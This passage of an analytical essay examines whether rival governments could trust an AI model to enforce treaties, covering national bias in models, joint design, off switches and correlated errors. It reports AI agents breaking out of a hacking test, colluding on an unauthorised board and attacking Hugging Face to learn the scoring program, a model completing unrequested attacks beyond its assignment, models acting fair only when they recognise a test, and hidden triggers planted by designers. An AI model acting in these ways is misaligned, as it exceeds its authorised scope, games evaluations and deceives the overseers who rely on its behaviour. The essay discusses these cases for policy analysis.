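American models' answers can also change with the language of the question. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in Nature, compared their answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. If language had made no difference, both figures would have been about 50%. An enforcer could reduce this problem by first translating every file into one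 language, but the parties would then have to agree on the language and trust the translation.

### Training data, designers and laws

The Nature paper traces part of this effect to training data. The researchers found news scripted by the Chinese state in a public collection of text used to train models. They then trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 more examples of such news. The retrained model gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original did nearly 80% of the time. A company in California could therefore build a model that leans towards Beijing on some questions without anyone in California or Beijing having planned it. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, whose training data are secret.

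A maker can also deliberately make its model partial. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes instructions for Qwen to focus on "China's achievements and contributions to the world" but to be neutral and objective about other countries. The evidence for these instructions is Qwen's own account, which may be partly invented.

Such instructions can work. When Salnikov and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, its preference for the American view fell from 81% to 5%. Governments could spend months testing an AI enforcer before approving it, and that work would be wasted if somebody could then add one sentence to its instructions.

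The law of a company's home country may leave it little choice about whether its model is partial. China requires providers of AI services to uphold "core socialist values". According to CEIAS, a company must submit a test of 2,000 questions before releasing a model. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

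In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the political priorities behind such rules. They gave models identical requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about collective action than about criticism.

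These refusals seem to reflect a particular government's concerns more than general caution, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the law caused them. Models from different countries also differ in their training data and their makers' decisions, so comparing them by origin cannot isolate the law's effect. Pan and Xu give a similar caveat.

A model may even apply the laws of countries where its maker is not based. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. They refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments that restrict such speech, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when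 it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so such refusals are avoidable.

The cause of a model's bias affects what the parties can do about it. They can read and rewrite an instruction fairly easily, but correcting a bias from the training data may require retraining the model. If the bias comes from the law, the maker will remain under pressure for as long as it works under that government, which can also change the rules after the treaty is in force.

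### How far designers can reduce bias

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias, so no model can be completely neutral. It adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight techniques for getting closer to it. This idea is useful for judging an enforcer, because a treaty could set the largest gap the parties would tolerate in a swap test. A gap of six percentage points would look small compared with the preference that judges on the International Court show for their own countries.

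Telling AI models to be unbiased does little. When Salnikov and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view of disputes with China rose from 81% to 83%.

More specific remedies have worked better. In the study by Abboud and colleagues, one Qwen model rejected the story for one country but not the other in 22% of the pairs involving rivals, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Telling it to accept the stated facts lowered its bias score by about 1.1 points, from roughly 5. In both model families that the researchers tested at different sizes, the larger model was also more even-handed. One of the larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, achieved this partly by refusing both versions of many cases, which would be of little use in an enforcer.

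According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on a test of political even-handedness. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the questions and graded its own product. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance already in them. Rivals would therefore take a risk by accepting one side's finished model on a promise to remove such guidance later.

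### Biases that tests can miss

Some biases do not depend on which countries are named. CEIAS found that the topic led the Chinese models to change the subject to China, whether the question concerned a friendly country or a hostile one. A swap test would miss this, since both versions would get the same answer. In treaty disputes, a model might apply Beijing's reading of "non-interference in internal affairs" equally to every country.

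Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. The scenarios of Abboud and colleagues were set in 2028, in towns with names like Eastville, and some models objected that the events had not happened. A model that can recognise invented cases could be fair in them and partial in real ones. Its designer might have trained it to do this, or it might have learned during training that fairness earns a reward when somebody is checking.

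A dishonest designer could make a model's bias very hard to find by tying it to a rare signal, such as an unusual phrase in a diplomatic note. If the phrase occurs in one file in 100,000, 1,000 randomly chosen test files have only about a 1% chance of including it. The designer's government could put the phrase in a real submission whenever it needed a favourable verdict.

Auditors can search for such planted aims directly. Researchers have practiced this by secretly training a model to pursue some aim and asking others to find it. The audits sometimes miss it. Suppose an official in Moscow thinks there is a 20% chance that an American model contains a planted aim, and that an audit would find one 70% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%. A British official who started at 1% would end at 0.3%. Both would have good reason to trust the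 model more, but they might still disagree about whether to let it judge.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Khrushchev assumed that an official who did not serve one bloc must be serving another. An AI system might serve neither the parties nor its designer, as several failures in 2026 showed involving agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that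 the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which was of no use to any government and which OpenAI had not asked for.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's staff had set up the tests incorrectly, so the case is weaker evidence about the models themselves.

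The UK's AI Security Institute produced more controlled evidence by running an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some of the model's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

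None of these systems was enforcing a treaty, but an AI enforcer could fail in the same way. If its designer had trained it to find as many breaches as possible, it might break into both governments' computers to look for evidence. It would pass a swap test, because it would treat both sides alike. It would also be free of national influence, as Hammarskjöld required of officials, but he also required them to follow the organisation's rules.

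Such a failure would also be hard to distinguish from espionage. If Russian officials found an American-built enforcer inside their defence ministry's network, they would have to decide whether it had exceeded its instructions or obeyed secret ones. In either case, the designer would deny ordering the intrusion.

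## Joint design of an enforcer by rival powers

Rival governments that would not trust each other's AI models could try to build an enforcer together. They would have to share control of its original design, its updates, appeals against its verdicts and the power to switch it off, because a designer could use any of these to influence it.

### Writing the rules

Joint control starts with written rules that every party accepts. Treaty negotiators already write such rules, but an AI model also needs guidance for cases the treaty does not cover. Some developers train their models on a "constitution", a plain-language document of principles, and use AI to check the models' answers against it.

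In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let the public help write a constitution for an AI model. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select rules, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the developer's own constitution.

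The public supplied the ideas, but four of the researchers turned them into the final text. Rivals could not leave that step to one side's staff, since a small change of wording might have decided whether the Congo mandate favoured Kasavubu or Lumumba. Even if rivals agree on the wording, the enforcer may not act as they agreed. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

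*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Rivals would first have to decide whose votes to count. Counting people would favor China and India, while counting states would favor Africa and Europe. Khrushchev counted people in 1960, when his bloc had few of the Assembly's votes.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuing process for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's. The same people would draft both, so that the minority's version was no worse written. An underdetermined provision would leave the answer to whoever applied it.

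These labels would at least make rivals admit what they had not agreed on. But a label does not settle whether a machine should close an airport. Beltoft and colleagues leave how a model behaves under contested provisions to its training and use, and suggest that it might present several positions or defer to a human. That would again give a designer or an official discretion over the decision.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their process and found that it could withstand bad faith from half the citizens if three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Two hostile blocs with equal seats would each doubt that the body met this condition. Beltoft and colleagues also acknowledge that whoever designs the procedure makes value choices that no one has yet authorised. Rivals would therefore have to negotiate the procedure before the rules.

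### Training the model and keeping it

The parties would next have to agree on the training data. Each would want to inspect all of it and object to parts, though no government could read that much text. Publishing the data is possible, since the Swiss model *Apertus* (2025) was released with its training data and code. But no rival governments are known to have chosen a model's training data together.

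The rival powers would also have to watch the training itself, because one party could secretly add examples or change the model at the end. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that could produce verifiable records of what a data centre had trained. It also considers moving all the most advanced AI development into one international project, but calls this "a significant political ask".

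A stronger party has good reason to refuse joint training, which could teach a rival how to build better models. Even research on verification can reveal unknown properties of a model and help one side more than the other, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). On 16 November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected. Washington is unlikely to train a powerful model with a government whose access to chips it is trying to limit.

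Rivals have cooperated on simpler equipment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking a limit on nuclear tests. This is encouraging for an enforcer that takes measurements, but the experiment did not require the two governments to agree on how a machine should interpret a constitution.

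Once the model existed, each party could keep an identical copy, run every case on it and check that the verdicts matched. No government could check Hammarskjöld's decisions this way. But a party with its own copy could also rehearse in private, rewording its evidence hundreds of times until the model accepted its excuse. A sealed machine that worked only with every party present would prevent this, but then any party could block a hearing by staying away.

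### Updates, appeals and the off switch

An enforcer would need updates as engineers found faults and governments developed new weapons. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with rules built into AI chips, says that a device should accept only updates that the appropriate parties have authorised. If every party must authorise an update, any one of them can block a repair, but if a majority is enough, the minority may be bound by rules it never accepted.

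One compromise is to keep a fallback version that no update can remove. This protects a party that dislikes later rules, but *Technical Options* warns that engineers could not repair security flaws in the fallback without the users' cooperation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan in which chips would automatically enforce rules agreed by several states, including limits on changing those rules later. It concludes that key parts of this plan are probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in early versions, so joint control of updates remains a proposal.

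A second AI model could hear appeals quickly, but it might miss the first model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

A panel of human experts would revive the argument over whether anyone can be neutral. Delegates working to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, argued about this in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they had long agreed that scientific advisers should act as individuals, but they could not agree on what to do if an adviser hid a conflict of interest, or whether to blame the government that had nominated him.

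Each party would also want a way to stop the enforcer if it went wrong, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. A switch that one party can use alone gives that party a veto over everything the machine does. If the switch needs everyone's consent, a country attacked by mistake would need its rival's agreement to stop the attack. A reasonable compromise would be to let any party pause the enforcer briefly and require a majority vote to extend the pause. This would not suit every emergency, since a three-day pause in September 1960 might have given Lumumba time to fly in his troops.

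Rival powers do not seem to have tried sharing an off switch. *International Security Applications* suggests a similar arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding operating licences. The paper predicts that states would use this power mainly as leverage in negotiations, as Moscow did with its veto over the choice of Secretary-General.

### Four ways to share control

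The rivals could train one model together, give each bloc its own model, or accept a model from a neutral state. The table compares these arrangements with their nearest counterparts around 1960.

| Arrangement | Earlier counterpart | Where a veto returns | Who might dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | A Secretary-General chosen by consent | Approval of the model and its updates | The party with the best developers |
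| One model per bloc, all must agree | Khrushchev's three-member executive | Every verdict | Whoever gains from inaction |
| One model per bloc, majority decides | The Vietnam commission on most questions | Approval of the scheme and any new voting rule | The maker of the third model |
| A neutral state's model | Hammarskjöld, a Swede | Approval of the model | The neutral state and its suppliers |

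The parties could veto a jointly trained model before it started work, but they could not veto its verdicts. Unlike a Secretary-General, who leaves after a few years, the model could stay in place indefinitely. The parties could give it a fixed term, but they might then fail to agree on a replacement, just as the Security Council has so far failed to agree on a new Secretary-General in 2026.

If all three models had to agree before acting, a bloc could train its own model never to rule against that bloc. The models would then act about as rarely as three partisan officials with vetoes, so replacing Khrushchev's three people with three models would gain little except speed.

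Majority voting would give the third model the deciding vote whenever the other two split. The neutral states would have to agree on who should build it, and might lack the money to train one from scratch. If they adapted an American or Chinese model, it could retain political guidance they had not noticed, which would in effect give one great power two votes.

A neutral state's model would avoid that problem if the state had trained it independently. The Swiss model Apertus is an example, though nobody designed it to enforce treaties. One of its recommended instructions is to "align with Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions". That is sensible for a Swiss chatbot, but a Chinese official could reasonably object to a judge that follows it. Russia has also listed Switzerland as an unfriendly state since 2022, when the Swiss adopted EU sanctions over Ukraine.

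Joint training seems best in theory, because no party could block a verdict and no single country would have made the model. But it also requires the most cooperation, and these governments want an enforcer because they cannot rely on each other to cooperate.

### When three models make the same mistake

A majority vote among models protects against errors only if the models tend to make different ones. Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, exactly two will be wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, of cases, and all three in 0.1%. The majority will therefore be wrong in 2.8% of cases.

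If the models always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and the second and third models add nothing. If they behave like a single model in half the cases and independently in the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

These figures assume that each model is designed to reach the right answer. If the accused state's model always acquits and the rival state's model always convicts, the third model decides alone and the error rate returns to 10%.

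Kim and colleagues measured how similar the errors of more than 350 models are. One of their datasets had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when their companies and architectures differed. This makes it harder for rivals to find three excellent judges with different weaknesses.

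In the study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A government might buy a model it believed was independent and get one very close to its rival's.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The calculation above depends on how often both are wrong in the first place, so the figure can't be used in it directly. When the only possible verdicts are "breach" and "no breach", two wrong models always agree. To set up a panel sensibly, the parties would have to test their three models on treaty cases with known answers and count how often more than one model got the same case wrong.

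An error shared by American, Chinese and neutral models would not necessarily favour one bloc. It might matter less to the great powers than to a small country wrongly accused because of it.

### One dispute over rules, or many over cases

If rival powers designed an enforcer together, much of Khrushchev's objection would shift from the official who decides cases to the people who write the rules. He would still ask who those people were and whose interests they served, but this shift could make the dispute easier to handle.

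In the Congo, Moscow had a say in the mandate but not in how officials interpreted it. With a jointly designed enforcer, Soviet experts would have helped settle the interpretation beforehand. They could have spent months on it, and Moscow could have refused to join if it disliked the result. Arguing over the rules once, with every party present, is fairer than arguing repeatedly over decisions that have already taken effect.

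Negotiations would be hardest once test runs showed each government how often a rule would favour it, but the results could also help them bargain. Suppose that a rule on evidence favours Washington in 60 of 100 trial disputes and Moscow in 40, while a rule on deadlines favours Moscow by the same margin. Each government would reject the rule that favours the other, but they could accept both rules together because the advantages cancel out.

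The bargain works only if both governments expect the same mix of disputes. If Moscow thinks that three quarters of future cases will depend on evidence, it expects to win 40% of those and 60% of the rest, or 45% overall, and may refuse. The governments could forbid testing until they had agreed on the rules, but then each would be approving a machine without knowing how it would behave.

The powers would argue again over each update. If three parties must all approve an update, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that ten updates in a row pass is only about 4%. A government could also block an urgent repair until it got a concession on something else.

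A veto over updates to the enforcer's rules is still less damaging than a veto over its decisions in individual cases. If the parties cannot agree on an update, the enforcer keeps applying rules they once accepted, whereas an executive that needs unanimity in each case may do nothing. The old rules might come to favour one side, which would then block any change. This could take decades under a treaty that limits something easy to count, but under a mandate to assist a government it could happen as soon as the government split, as the Congo's did within eight weeks of the UN mandate.

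### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have proposed an enforcer that rivals would design together. The nearest thing is a plan Donald Trump announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) quotes the passage in full and notes that no document explaining the plan accompanied the speech.

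Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the idea brilliant and suggested negotiating it and writing it into international agreements, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. He was more favourable to a machine enforcer than Khrushchev had been to any human official, but Russia gave up nothing by praising a system that did not exist.

In October the United States (2025) told an Assembly committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", which sounds less like a single system. At an event in Geneva that December, according to The Trench, American officials discussed using AI to help governments complete their reports and to flag worrying research. The senior official mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to make sure such a system worked.

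Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that no specialist expects AI alone to solve the convention's verification problem. Laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicines and weapons. He suggests keeping Trump interested by presenting the work as an export of American AI. That might succeed in Washington, but it would put the model, and probably its updates, under American control, and a system that everyone can trust would need a different arrangement.

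The convention's members were still arguing about more basic matters in August 2026. CBW Events reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in a passage on verification. India wanted any verification arrangement to treat all members equally. The group decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. It is due to meet again from 7 to 11 December.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to build an enforcer. Their September 2026 summit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

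Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. But even an incident channel would require the two governments to agree on a modest joint rule for how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Either side could test that threshold against past incidents.

Trump and Xi have since moved further from a machine that responds to breaches by itself. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump also told a summit there that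 he opposed global regulation that could restrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

Wider talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva two days later with an agreement to continue until 2028 but no binding limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Red Cross urging states never to hand "life-and-death decisions" to machines.

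A rule that humans must approve military action allows a machine to gather evidence or give an opinion on whether a state has broken a treaty. But the rivals must still agree on who approves the response, and on whether one person is enough.
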